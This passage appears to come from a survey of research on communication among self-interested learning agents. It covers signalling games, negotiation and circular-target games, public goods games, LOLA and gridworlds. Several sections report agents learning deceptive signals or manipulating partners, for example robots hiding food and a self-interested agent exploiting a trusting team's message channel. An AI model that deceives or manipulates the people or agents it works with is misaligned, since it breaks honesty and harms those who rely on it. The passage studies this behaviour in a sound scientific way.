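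This is the same 7/8 threshold, but it now applies only to agents that send the signal, not to the whole population. A tiny minority of signallers can therefore convert everyone else, as long as more than seven eighths of the signallers hunt stag with each other. Robson's argument covers any game with several evolutionarily stable strategies that earn different payoffs. It requires an unused signal, because natives that already send A and hunt hare have the same effect as mimics.

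### Information that disappears

Once the handshakers have taken over the stag hunt, everyone sends A, so a hunter learns nothing from hearing it. The signal was informative only while the population was mixed. Skyrms attributes the large changes in basins of attraction to this transient information. He also found that signals change which equilibria are stable, as the all-hare population above illustrates, and create new equilibria in which several strategies coexist.

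In some of these mixtures, signals stay informative. Suppose half the hunters play AHS and half play BSH, so that each hunts hare with its own type and stag with the other. A hunter earns 7 with its own type and 9 with the other, or 8 on average. If one type becomes rarer, it meets the other more often and earns more, which restores the balance. A mutant that always hunts hare would earn 7.5. The population is therefore stable, although it does worse than one in which everybody hunts stag.

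Even shared interests do not guarantee that evolution produces an informative code. Skyrms (2010) explains in *Signals* that in the simplest common-interest game, with equally likely states, every equilibrium except perfect signalling is unstable. The argument can fail if one state is much more likely than the other. When one state occurs 99% of the time, a receiver that ignores messages and always acts as if that state holds is right 99% of the time, so mutants that signal have little to gain. A simulation that ends in babbling is therefore weak evidence of a conflict of interest unless the same agents learn to communicate when their interests coincide.

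### A zero-sum game that never settles

In a two-player zero-sum game, messages cannot raise the payoff that either player can guarantee itself. However, the philosopher Elliott Wagner proved that dynamics that never converge can sustain partial information transfer in a zero-sum signalling game. Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021) cite his result in *Emergent Communication under Competition* as an example of surprising out-of-equilibrium behaviour.

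The earlier coin-guessing game gives a simplified picture of how this can happen. Suppose that a share s of senders name the true side of the coin and the rest name the wrong side. A share r of receivers believe the message and the rest guess the opposite. The receiver then wins with probability

1/2 + (2s − 1)(2r − 1)/2

When most senders are truthful, receivers do better by believing them, so the share of receivers who believe, r, rises. Once most receivers believe, senders do better by lying, so the share of truthful senders, s, falls below 1/2. Receivers then do better by disbelieving, and once most of them disbelieve, senders do better by telling the truth. Under replicator dynamics, the product r(1 − r)s(1 − s) stays constant, so the two populations circle the point where both shares are 1/2 without reaching it. At almost every moment, the messages are informative and the guesses depend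 on the coin. Over a full cycle, however, receivers win exactly half the time, so neither side gains from the channel in the long run.

Exploration can stop these cycles. If we add the exploration term from Q-learning to both sides, the product grows until both shares reach 1/2, which is babbling. To the extent that the equation describes them, Q-learners that explore at a constant rate should therefore stop communicating in this game. So whether signals stay informative in a zero-sum game can depend on the learning rule as well as the payoffs.

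### Robots competing for food

In 2007, Dario Floreano, Sara Mitri and colleagues published an experiment that varied how closely the interests of evolving robots aligned. Colonies of ten robots searched an arena for food while avoiding a poison source that looked the same from a distance. Each robot could switch on a blue light that the others could see. An artificial genome determined each robot's response to what it sensed, and the next generation's genomes came from successful robots.

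The experimenters varied whether the robots in a colony were genetically similar or unrelated, and whether selection acted on the performance of whole colonies or of individuals. Only unrelated robots under individual selection correspond to self-interested agents, because a robot that helps its relatives also helps copies of its own genome, and selection on whole colonies works like a shared reward.

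Useful signals about the location of food evolved readily among related robots and under colony-level selection. Unrelated robots under individual selection evolved deceptive signals instead, and their colonies performed worse than they would have without the ability to signal. Rewarding each robot for its own foraging was enough to produce deception, without any reward for deceiving. *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser, 2022) describes this kind of deception as a way to reduce competition for food by harming opponents.

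In 2009, Mitri, Floreano and Laurent Keller published a second experiment that showed more of how the conflict developed. The first generations emitted light at random. As the robots became better at finding food, they gathered around it, so the light was brightest there and helped others find the food faster. Because the robots were competing for that food, selection then favoured those that revealed less about its location.

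The information in the light fell quickly but never reached zero. As the light became less informative, concealing the food brought less advantage, until selection was too weak to remove the variation that mutation kept adding. The robots settled into a state near babbling, with considerable variety in how they signalled. From an equilibrium analysis alone, we would probably miss both the early period of useful signals and the small amount of information that remained.

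### Reinforcement learners with a bias

Condorelli and Furlan (2023), in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, tested which equilibrium independent learners reach in the Crawford–Sobel game with an upward bias b. In their version, the state is equally likely to be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. The sender has six messages, and the receiver has eleven actions from 0 to 1.

The sender's table holds an estimated payoff for each message in each state, and the receiver's table holds one for each action after each message. Neither agent remembers earlier rounds, so the setting resembles a large population of strangers. Exploration fades over time, and the policies settle after about 200,000 to 3.2 million interactions, depending on how fast it fades. The study reports 1,000 simulations for each configuration.

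With six states, we can calculate the best equilibrium by the same reasoning as in the continuous game. A sender in the highest state of one group must not prefer the action for the next group up.

| Bias b | States grouped by message in the best equilibrium | Receiver's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 | Each state separate | 0 |
| 0.1 to 0.15 | 0; 0.2 and 0.4; 0.6 to 1 | 0.017 |
| 0.15 to 0.2 | 0 and 0.2; 0.4 to 1 | 0.037 |
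| 0.2 to 0.3 | 0; 0.2 to 1 | 0.067 |
| Above 0.3 | All together (babbling) | 0.117 |

The learners nearly always converged to this kind of grouped equilibrium, and their messages became less informative as the bias rose. For biases between 0.1 and 0.3, they reached either the best equilibrium or the second-best, which becomes the best at a higher bias. Babbling was always an equilibrium, but the learners communicated substantially whenever another equilibrium existed, which answers part of the question that theory leaves open.

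The learners did not always find the best equilibrium, though. Full honesty is an equilibrium up to b = 0.1, but they reached it only when the bias was close to zero. By about b = 0.05, they had already dropped to the equilibrium in the second row of the table. Letting them explore for longer brought them closer to the best equilibrium.

These patterns held when the numbers of states, messages and actions changed, and when the losses had a different shape. But in one variation, where low states were more likely than high ones, the receiver got a lower payoff than under babbling and the sender got a higher one. This manipulation should not last, because the receiver could do better by ignoring the messages. Condorelli and Furlan say they have no convincing explanation, but suspect that it arises because the receiver sometimes has several equally good actions.

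Calvano and colleagues got a different outcome by changing the receiver. Their sender is a softmax Q-learner, but their receiver always knows the sender's current policy and responds optimally to it. This receiver represents people who learn how a recommendation algorithm behaves faster than the algorithm changes. They prove that if the bias b exceeds half the distance between neighbouring states, no equilibrium of the game is a stable outcome of learning. With the 21 states they simulated, that threshold is 0.025.

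In their simulations at biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the sender's policy cycled. The sender used the same message for many high states. In lower states it nearly revealed the state, but it kept learning to send the message for a slightly higher one. The message for the lowest state gradually fell out of use, and the receiver began to treat it as uninformative. Senders in middle states could then use it to get an intermediate action, and the cycle continued.

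On average, both agents did better than in the best equilibrium, and they communicated more than equilibrium theory allows. This is possible because the sender does not maximise its reward. At any moment it could gain by exaggerating more, but it learns to do so gradually, while the receiver adjusts at once.

It is unclear why one pair of algorithms settles and the other cycles. The receivers differ in speed, and Calvano and colleagues' sender never completely stops exploring. Letting exploration fade more slowly helped Condorelli and Furlan's agents, but in Calvano and colleagues' biased simulations, it eventually lowered the sender's payoff.

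Exploration interferes with communication even when the sender and receiver have no conflict of interest. In 1,000 runs that started from babbling and had no bias, Calvano and colleagues' sender achieved between 98% and 99.5% of the possible gain from communication. If a sender sometimes experiments, each message is slightly unreliable, so the receiver responds cautiously. The sender then learns to exaggerate to compensate, and neighbouring states end up sharing a message. Something similar may explain why Condorelli and Furlan's learners gave up full honesty at biases that would have allowed it.

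### Cheap talk with random exploration

Exploration is more helpful in *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system* (Song, Shen and colleagues, 2026). The paper simulates 2,500 players who can send a signal (A) or stay silent (N) before playing a form of the prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating means giving up some payoff to give the partner a larger benefit. This gives the usual eight strategies, with N in place of B. All of them carry a small reasoning cost except ACC, which means signalling and always cooperating, and NDD, which means staying silent and always defecting.

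At each update, a randomly chosen player switches to a random strategy with a probability called the exploration rate. Otherwise, the player considers copying a neighbour, and is more likely to do so the more that neighbour has earned. In the main simulations, each player interacts with about four neighbours on a grid, a small-world network or a random network.

Without exploration, most runs ended in either full cooperation or full defection. Average cooperation peaked at an exploration rate of about 0.001 on all three networks. It fell at higher rates, then rose towards 50% as behaviour became nearly random.

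Near the peak, the population moved through a cycle:

NDD → ACD → ACC → NDC → NDD

The ACD players are Robson's handshakers. They form clusters among the silent defectors and spread. ACC players then grow inside the clusters, where they cooperate without the payoff penalty for reasoning. Because they also cooperate with silent partners, they can be exploited by the NDC players, which Song and colleagues call "specious cooperators". NDC players defect against anyone who signals but cooperate with each other, in effect using silence as a second secret handshake. Silent defectors can mimic this handshake without penalty, and the population returns to where it started. If exploration is too rare, the population spends long periods stuck in defection, and if it is too common, the clusters break up before they can grow.

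Whether the channel has this effect depends on the network. When any player could meet any other, there was no cooperation without exploration, and exploration raised it only trivially, as the analysis of mimics would suggest. On scale-free networks, where a few players have very many neighbours, cooperation was almost complete without exploration, and exploration only reduced it. Zollman (2005), in *Talking to Neighbors*, had already found that results "depart strikingly" from earlier models when the players of a stag hunt with signals have fixed neighbours.

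The dilemmas were also mild, because Song and colleagues sampled games in which the benefit of cooperation was at least 4.3 times its cost. In the runs they used to illustrate the cycle, the benefit was 51 times the cost. When the benefit was near the low end of their range relative to the cost, or when the reasoning cost was high, exploration no longer produced a peak. The results are therefore evidence about talk combined with local interaction and a large benefit from cooperation relative to its cost, but only weak evidence about the effect of talk by itself.

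### What these models leave out

A table of payoffs treats every state and message as separate, so an agent that learns what to say in one state learns nothing about similar states. Neural networks generalise, which can speed up learning but can also make a change in one situation affect behaviour in others. Evolutionary models avoid the problem by listing every strategy in advance. This is practical with two messages and eight strategies, but not when agents see camera images and choose words from a vocabulary.

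Most of these agents also have no memory of individual partners, so they cannot punish a liar or build a reputation. They do not try to influence how others learn either. Calvano and colleagues conjecture that a patient receiver could train the sender to use the receiver's preferred policy by penalising other messages, but they leave that case for future work. If the receiver instead learns more slowly than the sender, messages might become less informative or turn into babbling.

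The Crawford–Sobel simulations also test only a mild conflict of interest, because in the standard version the two agents disagree about the action but prefer the same equilibrium. Condorelli and Furlan ask what would happen in games where one equilibrium favours the sender and another favours the receiver. Communication might break down, or one agent might lead the other to its own preferred equilibrium.

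## Deep reinforcement learning in signalling and negotiation games

Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks instead of tables, so its agents can handle many more situations and longer messages. In an influential early experiment, self-interested agents of this kind did not use cheap talk, and the researchers concluded that language needs cooperation. Three years later, Noukhovitch and colleagues challenged that conclusion, first with a simpler game and then with the original one.

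### The negotiation game

In *Emergent communication through negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018), two agents divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, with up to five of each. Each agent has private values for the three items, between 0 and 10 per unit. The agents take turns to propose a division, and either can end the game by accepting the other's latest proposal. If they run out of turns, or one accepts a proposal for more items than the pool contains, both get nothing.

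With a fixed limit of ten turns, the first agent learned to wait until the end and then make a lopsided offer that the second had to accept. The experimenters therefore set a random limit of between 4 and 10 turns for each game.

The agents could have two channels. The proposal channel is binding and shows each agent the other's proposals. The linguistic channel is for cheap talk, in strings of symbols that have no meaning at first. Closing the proposal channel hides the proposals, but they still determine who gets what, so an agent that accepts one does so without seeing it.

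One of the games printed in the paper shows how agents can negotiate through proposals alone. The pool held five peppers, five cherries and one strawberry. The first agent valued them at 8, 7 and 1 points per unit, and the second at 8, 3 and 2. The first agent opened by asking for four strawberries among other things, which would have earned both agents nothing. The second agent asked for four peppers and two cherries, and two turns later for four peppers and one cherry. This change reduced its own share by 3 points and increased its partner's by 7. The last proposal would give the first agent 37 points and the second 35, for a total of 72 out of a possible 77.

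The experimenters trained some pairs in which each agent received only its own reward, and other pairs in which both received the sum of the two rewards. The table shows the total reward as a fraction of the maximum, averaged over 20 training runs.

| | Proposals | Cheap talk | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested agents | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Reward-sharing agents | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

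Two simple rules help to interpret these numbers. An item is worth 5 to each agent on average, and the higher of the two agents' values averages 6.8, so giving everything to one agent achieves about 73% of the maximum. If that agent instead keeps only the items it values above 5 and leaves the rest to its partner, the figure rises to about 93%, even though neither agent has learned anything about the other.

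When the self-interested agents could not see each other's proposals, they did about as well as the first rule. Cao and colleagues report that these agents "randomly alternate taking all the items", and most of their messages repeated a single symbol. When proposals were visible, the agents divided the items roughly equally, and each got more than half of what the whole pool was worth to it.

The reward-sharing agents did well even without a communication channel, and cheap talk closed most of the remaining gap. The second agent described its values, and the first used the description to find a good division. A classifier trained on the messages predicted the second agent's values correctly 81% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. For the self-interested agents, the same test had an accuracy of 21% for one agent's values and 25% for the other's.

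### What the negative result shows

Hiding the proposals is enough to explain why cheap talk failed when it was the only channel. A self-interested agent whose proposal is hidden does best to claim everything it values, whatever it has said. Claiming less would earn it less if the partner accepted, and would not make the partner more likely to accept, since the partner cannot see the proposal. A promise to leave something for the partner is therefore no more credible than a promise to cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Cao and colleagues took their results as evidence that language needs cooperation to emerge, but we should expect cheap talk to fail in this setting even between agents that already share a working language.

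The condition with both channels is a fairer test, since agents can see the offers and could use cheap talk to explain what they want. Self-interested agents scored 0.87 when offers were visible, with or without cheap talk. Reward-sharing agents did not benefit from it either. They scored 0.99 with cheap talk alone but 0.92 with both channels, which the paper attributes to difficulties in optimisation. If agents with identical interests did not learn to talk when proposals were visible, we can infer little about self-interested agents' incentives from their failure to do so.

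The paper also suggests that the agents' lack of memory contributed. If the same two agents negotiated repeatedly and remembered earlier games, one could punish the other for a proposal that did not match its words.

In another experiment, one agent learned to negotiate with a community of ten, of which either one or five shared rewards. When partners carried name tags, a self-interested agent learned which ones it could exploit. When proposals were visible, only one partner shared rewards and the self-interested agent moved first, name tags raised its reward against that partner from 81% to 96% of the pool's full value to it. The self-interested agent therefore benefited from knowing its partner's identity, even though it had no use for cheap talk.

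Cao and colleagues describe their findings as consistent with Crawford and Sobel's theory, which rules out communication only when the conflict of interest is large enough. It is hard to say whether the conflict in the negotiation game is that large, because the game has no measure of how far apart the agents' interests are.

### A game with adjustable conflict

Noukhovitch and colleagues designed a game that lets experimenters directly set how much the agents' interests conflict. The sender has a random target on a circle, and the receiver's target lies b degrees further round. The sender observes its target and sends a message, and the receiver then chooses a point on the circle. Each agent's loss is the angle between that point and its own target.

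If the receiver learns nothing from the message, each target is equally likely to be at any distance from the chosen point, between 0° and 180°, so each agent's average loss is 90°. When b, the angle between the two targets, is 0°, the agents' interests are identical. When b is 180°, the targets are on opposite sides of the circle and the two losses always add up to 180°, so the game is zero-sum. At intermediate values of b, the losses add up to b for any point on the shorter arc between the targets.

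| Conflict b | Receiver reaches its own target | Receiver stops halfway | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | receiver 0°, sender 30° | 15° each | 90° each |
| 90° | receiver 0°, sender 90° | 45° each | 90° each |
| 120° | receiver 0°, sender 120° | 60° each | 90° each |
| 180° | receiver 0°, sender 180° | 90° each | 90° each |

The researchers used standard reinforcement learning to train pairs of agents at seven levels of b. The agents transferred less information as b increased, and a negligible amount at around 120°. Agents with partly conflicting interests can therefore learn to use cheap talk without being rewarded for cooperating.

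The decline is roughly what we would expect from the table. When b is below 90°, the sender gains from informing the receiver even if the receiver acts only in its own interest. Above 90°, the sender gains only if the receiver stops short of its own target, which a self-interested receiver has no reason to do.

The agents' communication at small but positive values of b is harder to explain, because no informative equilibrium exists on a circle if the receiver has one fixed reply to each message. As in the Crawford–Sobel game, each message would stand for an interval of states, here an arc of the circle, and each arc would have to be 4b longer than its neighbour on one side. Intervals on a line can keep growing until the range ends, but the last arc of a circle is next to the first. The lengths would therefore have to increase all the way round and still return to the starting length, which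 is possible only if b is zero.

Training therefore cannot settle on an informative code in which each agent responds optimally to the other. The sender can always gain by switching to a message whose reply is closer to its target. The receiver then gains by moving its replies further round, which makes it worthwhile for the sender to switch again. If both learn at similar speeds, the code could keep rotating while each message remains informative. The cycles in Calvano and colleagues' 2026 simulations had a similar cause, since their sender kept exaggerating and the receiver kept correcting for it.

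Garrido-Merchán's claim that informative protocols survive training only if they are equilibria does not seem to hold in the circular game. An equilibrium analysis would predict babbling at every positive b, which would not explain most of the agents' behaviour.

The experiment shows that communication is possible at these levels of conflict, but it is weaker evidence of how often communication would occur. Noukhovitch and colleagues chose hyperparameters (learning rates and similar settings) that gave a low joint loss. Silence gives a high joint loss whenever b is well below 180°, so this selection favours settings in which agents communicate. The game is also very small, with two agents, one message and one action. In a larger environment, a sender has to learn which of its observations matter to the receiver, and the receiver has to connect messages to rewards that may arrive much later.

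### Communication and manipulation

A low joint loss can hide a bad outcome for one agent. When b is 120° and the receiver reaches its own target, the joint loss is 120°, compared with 180° under silence. The channel looks useful by that measure, but the sender's loss has risen from 90° to 120°.

Noukhovitch and colleagues therefore compare each agent's average loss with what it would be without messages. They call the result communication only if both agents do better, which in the circular game means that both average losses are below 90°. If one agent gains at the other's expense, they call it manipulation. In the zero-sum case, any information transfer that benefits one agent is manipulation, because the other's loss rises by the same amount.

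Manipulation appeared in the experiments when the sender could send a continuous value instead of choosing from a fixed set of symbols. In these runs, the receiver learned to use the sender's messages against the sender's interest. The messages were so informative that the sender would have done better to send nothing useful. The receiver was therefore the manipulator, although the term usually describes a sender who lies to a receiver.

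The sender could have protected itself by sending a constant value or noise, and it is unclear why it did not learn to do so. One possible reason is that a network's continuous output tends to vary with its input unless training suppresses the variation, so the sender may have revealed information without gaining anything from it. With discrete symbols, many targets can share a message, which limits how much the receiver can learn from each message.

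### The negotiation game again

Noukhovitch and colleagues also returned to the negotiation game, but could not reproduce the earlier result for cheap talk. To examine whether self-interested agents would choose to reveal their proposals, they let each agent hide its proposals from its partner.

The agent that moved first learned to hide its proposals. This was sensible because it did better when neither side communicated, even though the number of turns was randomised to prevent a first-mover advantage. Revealing its proposals might have increased the total reward, but not enough for the first agent to gain from it.

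When the researchers changed the rule for ending a negotiation, both agents learned to communicate. They conclude that communication emerges in this game only if both agents benefit. On this account, the conflict over the items was less of an obstacle than the way the original rules rewarded silence.

This is good evidence that the rules of the original game contributed to its negative result. It is weaker evidence for cheap talk in negotiations, because a proposal is binding once accepted, so agents that reveal their proposals do not have to make an unenforceable promise believable.

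The comparison with silence also depends on details that seem unrelated to communication. In the circular game, both agents get the same loss if they stay silent, but in a negotiation, what each agent gets without communicating depends on who moves first, how long the negotiation can last and what happens if it fails. Two experiments with the same items, values and channel could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether self-interested agents communicate.

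### How to measure communication

In the circular game, the receiver only responds to messages, so lower losses are good evidence that it has learned from the messages. Rewards are harder to interpret when both agents also take other actions, because an algorithm may improve those actions without improving communication, and agents may coordinate by a convention that needs no messages.

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) defined positive signalling and positive listening and showed how one can occur without the other. Two agents exchanged messages and then each chose an action. Both could see the payoff table, which gave them partly different interests. When the table stayed the same throughout training, the agents never learned to communicate, whichever table was used. They settled on a single action in games with some common interest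 and cycled between actions in zero-sum games. Messages added little because the agents could adapt directly to each other's actions.

When the researchers drew a new payoff table for every round, the messages began to predict what the sender would do next. A measure called speaker consistency captures this relationship:

SC = Σ p(a, m) log [ p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m)) ]

The sum runs over the sender's actions a and messages m, where p(a, m) is how often they occur together, and p(a) and p(m) are how often each occurs overall. The score is zero if the messages are independent of the actions. With two actions per player, the score averaged 0.20, which looked like evidence of communication.

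The researchers then replaced each message with a random one before the other agent received it, so the original messages could not influence that agent. The score was still 0.20 because the same network layers produced both the action and the message, so situations that led to different actions also tended to produce different messages. When they used separate networks for actions and messages, the score dropped to 0.03.

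Lowe and colleagues propose measuring listening by the causal influence of communication. The experimenter keeps the situation fixed, substitutes each possible message in turn, and records how the listener's action probabilities change. In 89% of games with two actions per player, and in more than 99% of games with eight, the listener's score was within 2% of the score for a listener that ignored messages. Other tests showed that messages added little to what an agent could already infer about its opponent from the payoff table.

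Changing the message directly is important because correlations between messages and actions can also fail to show that an agent is listening. Suppose the sender always announces its action truthfully, and the listener always chooses the best reply. If the payoffs change at random from round to round, the best reply to a given announcement changes too. Averaged over many rounds, the listener's actions appear unrelated to the messages, even though it uses every one.

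These measures don't account for rewards, so they cannot distinguish communication from manipulation. A receiver that uses a sender's messages against the sender's interest would score highly for listening, and the sender would score highly for signalling. We also need to know what each agent would have earned without communication.

Researchers should train the silent agents without a channel from the start, because removing it later can lower performance even if the messages contained no useful information.

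The scrambled messages also suggest how manipulation might start. A sender's network can reveal something about its plans as a side effect of learning to act, even if the sender gains nothing by revealing it. If a receiver learns to use that information, the sender then has to learn to hide it.

### Public goods and uneven information

In the circular game, the level of conflict of interest changes only from one training run to the next. In *Emergent Cooperation and Deception in Public Good Games*, Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2023) varied it from one game to the next, so the same agents had to cope with several levels of conflict. In a public goods game, each of n players has four coins and keeps them or puts them all into a common pot. The pot is multiplied by a factor f and shared equally among all players, whether they contributed or not.

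A player that contributes gives up 4 coins and gets back 4f/n, so contributing is in its own interest only if f exceeds n. The group gains from contributions whenever f exceeds 1, so the game is a social dilemma when f is between 1 and n. In the two-player version, f was 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5, so only f = 1.5 was a dilemma. At 0.5, contributing reduced the total number of coins, and at 2.5 and 3.5 it was in each player's own interest.

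Some agents saw f exactly, and others saw it with random noise. In one experiment, an informed agent could send messages to an uncertain one. The table shows how often each contributed.

| Factor f | Uncertain agent, silence | Uncertain agent, messages | Informed agent, silence | Informed agent, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17% | 95% | 0% | 9% |
| 1.5 | 36% | 96% | 1% | 17% |
| 2.5 | 61% | 97% | 100% | 89% |
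| 3.5 | 80% | 97% | 100% | 90% |

By our calculation from these frequencies, messages raised the informed agent's average payoff across the four games from about 7.5 to 8.7 coins and lowered the uncertain agent's from about 7.5 to 6.9. Orzan and colleagues describe this as deception, and it fits the definition of manipulation.

It involved little information transfer, however. With messages, the uncertain agent contributed almost every time, whatever the value of f. Without messages, it had used its noisy observations to contribute more often when f was high, and it could have done so again by ignoring the messages.

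The training method may explain why the receiver kept listening. The experimenters added two terms to the agents' training objectives. One encouraged senders to make their messages depend on what they observed, and the other encouraged receivers to let messages change their actions. A receiver trained this way is not purely self-interested, because its training objective favours being influenced even when that lowers its payoff. The experiment therefore shows that an informed agent can exploit a partner trained to listen. A partner trained only on its own reward might learn to stop listening.

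Giving the uncertain agent an explicit statistical model of its observations also made it less vulnerable. Messages then raised its contributions in the dilemma from 54% to 64%, compared with from 36% to 96% without the model.

The added training terms also make the study's more encouraging results harder to interpret. Messages raised contributions in the dilemma from 2% to 32% when both agents saw f exactly, and from 16% to 65% when both were uncertain and modelled their uncertainty. But each game lasts a single round, so an agent in the dilemma does better by keeping its coins, whatever messages were sent. If the agents had been maximising only their own payoffs, these contributions should not have lasted.

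Messages sometimes reduced contributions that would have benefited everyone. With three fully informed players and f = 3.5, each player gains by contributing, but contributions fell from 95% without messages to 33% with them. With three uncertain players that modelled their uncertainty, messages brought contributions to between 73% and 82% at every value of f, including 0.5, where every contribution halves in value. The channel, together with the added terms, seems to have made these agents less responsive to their incentives, which probably explains some of the extra cooperation in the dilemmas.

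### Learners that anticipate each other

All the agents described so far treat their partner's policy as fixed each time they update their own. *Learning with opponent-learning awareness* (2017) introduced LOLA, a method in which each agent also accounts for how its behaviour will affect what the others learn.

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of two agents' policies, and V₁ and V₂ their expected returns. An ordinary learner changes θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂), treating θ₂ as fixed. A LOLA learner assumes that its partner is about to take a learning step Δθ₂ = η ∂V₂/∂θ₂, where η is the size of the step, and tries to increase

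V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ · ∂V₁/∂θ₂

Since V₂ depends on both agents' policies, the partner's step depends on θ₁. The extra term therefore gives the first agent a reason to steer its partner's learning in a useful direction. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two LOLA agents learned to reciprocate cooperation, whereas ordinary independent learners ended up defecting.

The same idea applies to messages. A sender in the circular game gains immediately by switching to a message with a more favourable reply, but the receiver then learns to adjust that reply. An ordinary learner considers only the immediate gain, while a LOLA learner also considers the receiver's adjustment. In an earlier version of their paper, Noukhovitch and colleagues reported that LOLA improved and stabilised communication in the circular game, especially when the conflict of interest was large. Self-interested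 agents may therefore have difficulty communicating partly because of short-sighted learning, in addition to their incentives.

This evidence comes from a very simple game, and LOLA does not always work as well in more complex ones. In *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues found that LOLA often fails to learn reciprocal cooperation when neural networks represent more complex policies. One reason is that LOLA's update depends on how the policy is parameterised, so two networks that behave identically can learn differently. *COLA* also points out that a LOLA agent models its partner as an ordinary learner, so if both agents use LOLA, each is wrong about how the other will learn.

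LOLA also requires more information than independent learning. An agent needs to know or estimate its partner's policy and rewards to predict the partner's next step. A self-interested partner might prefer to hide both, particularly if it expects the other agent to use them to influence its learning.

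## Gridworld experiments with contested resources

A gridworld is a simulated map of square cells on which agents move one step at a time. Besides communicating, the agents collect things, block each other's way and reveal information by where they move. When several agents want the same cells or food, an agent's information is often more useful to it if the others don't have it.

### A reward for being listened to

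In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) trained groups of five agents in two gridworlds where each agent gets a point for every apple it collects. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and an agent cannot collect apples while cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when there are more apples nearby, so a group that picks too quickly ends up with none. In both games, agents can fire a beam that takes 1 point from the agent firing it and 50 from any agent it hits. Researchers call such games sequential social dilemmas because cooperating or defecting takes many steps instead of a single choice.

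The agents could also send one symbol per step, which all the others received at the next step. When apples were the agents' only reward, Jaques and colleagues found almost no sign that listeners' actions depended on which symbol they received.

They then paid the agents for having an effect. The influence reward for sender k is

c_k = Σ_j D_KL[ p(a_j | m_k, s_j) ‖ p(a_j | s_j) ]

where the sum runs over the other agents j, m_k is the symbol that k sent, s_j is what agent j observes and a_j is its next action. The second distribution is what j would do on average over all the symbols k might have sent. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they differ. Suppose a sender uses two symbols equally often, and a listener cleans the river with probability 0.9 after one and 0.1 after the other. On average it cleans half the time, so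 either symbol earns the sender 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37. If the listener ignores the symbols, the sender earns nothing.

The part of each agent that chose symbols was trained on αe + βc, where e is the reward from the game and α and β are weights. The part that chose actions was trained only on e. With this change, the groups learned faster and collected more for most of training than groups with an ordinary channel. The table gives each group's total reward at the end of training. It includes two versions with no message channel, in which agents were rewarded for influencing each other through their visible actions.

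| | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| No channel, no influence reward | 89 | 485 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence through actions, computed from the other agents' policies | 190 | 1073 |
| Influence through actions, computed from predictions of the other agents | 392 | 588 |

The channel itself may therefore have contributed little. In Cleanup, both versions without messages did better than the version with them. One agent there developed its own signal by moving only when it was going for an apple. A neighbour that could not see the apples could tell from this movement whether there were any.

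It is also doubtful whether these senders count as self-interested. In Cleanup, the best setting of α was zero, so the part of the agent that chose symbols was not rewarded for the apples the agent collected. It gained nothing by concealing information and was rewarded for sending whatever made others react. In Harvest, α was 1, but the weight on influence was 4.8. The experiment shows that a channel becomes useful when agents are rewarded for influence itself, but it does not show that self-interested agents would make it useful.

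Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent's actions can influence others in uncooperative ways, but argue that its messages cannot. A listener can ignore messages and learns only from its own reward, so it should respond only to messages that help it. Agents who were influenced more also tended to earn more, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest across 100 combinations of settings and random seeds.

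I would put limited weight on the correlation, since training that goes well for other reasons could raise both numbers. The argument about listeners is better, but it applies only to listeners who keep learning, and it doesn't cover the sender. An agent that gets more reward from influence than from apples might tell its neighbours about apples it could have eaten itself. The neighbours would gain, and the sender would collect less than if it had stayed silent. This is manipulation in the sense used here, even though every message was true. Jaques and colleagues say that a liar would lose its influence over time in their games because the same agents keep meeting, but that this might not hold in one-shot interactions.

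### One self-interested agent in a trusting team

Blumenkamp and Prorok studied agents that cannot ignore the messages they receive. A neural network turns what each agent sees into a list of numbers, rather than a symbol the agent chooses, and sends it to all agents within range. Those agents combine it with the other lists they receive and pass the result on, so information can travel across the map in several hops. Each agent then acts on the combined result. The whole channel is differentiable, so training can pass error signals back through it.

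They used three tasks:

- In coverage, six agents explore a map of 24 by 24 cells, of which 40% are obstacles. An agent gets a point whenever it enters a cell that nobody has visited.
- In split coverage, a wall with one opening divides the map. The six agents start on the left, and only cells on the right earn points.
- In path planning, 16 agents share a map of 12 by 12 cells laid out like a warehouse. Each has its own goal and gets a point for every step it spends there, up to 50. Two agents cannot occupy the same cell, and agents cannot see each other's positions or goals, so they rely on messages to stay out of each other's way.

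Training had three phases. First, a team learned to maximise the sum of its members' rewards. Blumenkamp and Prorok then replaced one member with a self-interested agent, which learned to maximise its own reward while the rest of the team stayed frozen. They compared a version of this agent that could send messages with one that could not. Finally, the team resumed training with the self-interested agent present. The table shows average returns per agent.

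| | Coverage | Split coverage | Path planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original team member | 67.1 | 52.9 | 29.1 |
| Self-interested agent, silent | 45.5 | 27.6 | 17.8 |
| Self-interested agent, sending messages | 103.7 | 90.9 | 37.7 |
| Team member, when that agent is silent | 58.6 | 47.5 | 28.0 |
| Team member, when it sends messages | 45.6 | 34.8 | 8.9 |
| Self-interested agent, after the team retrains | 32.9 | 10.4 | 5.6 |
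| Team member, after the team retrains | 60.8 | 50.8 | 27.1 |

Without messages, the self-interested agent did worse than the team members in every task. Its return rose by 128%, 229% and 112% when messages were added, and it overtook the team members.

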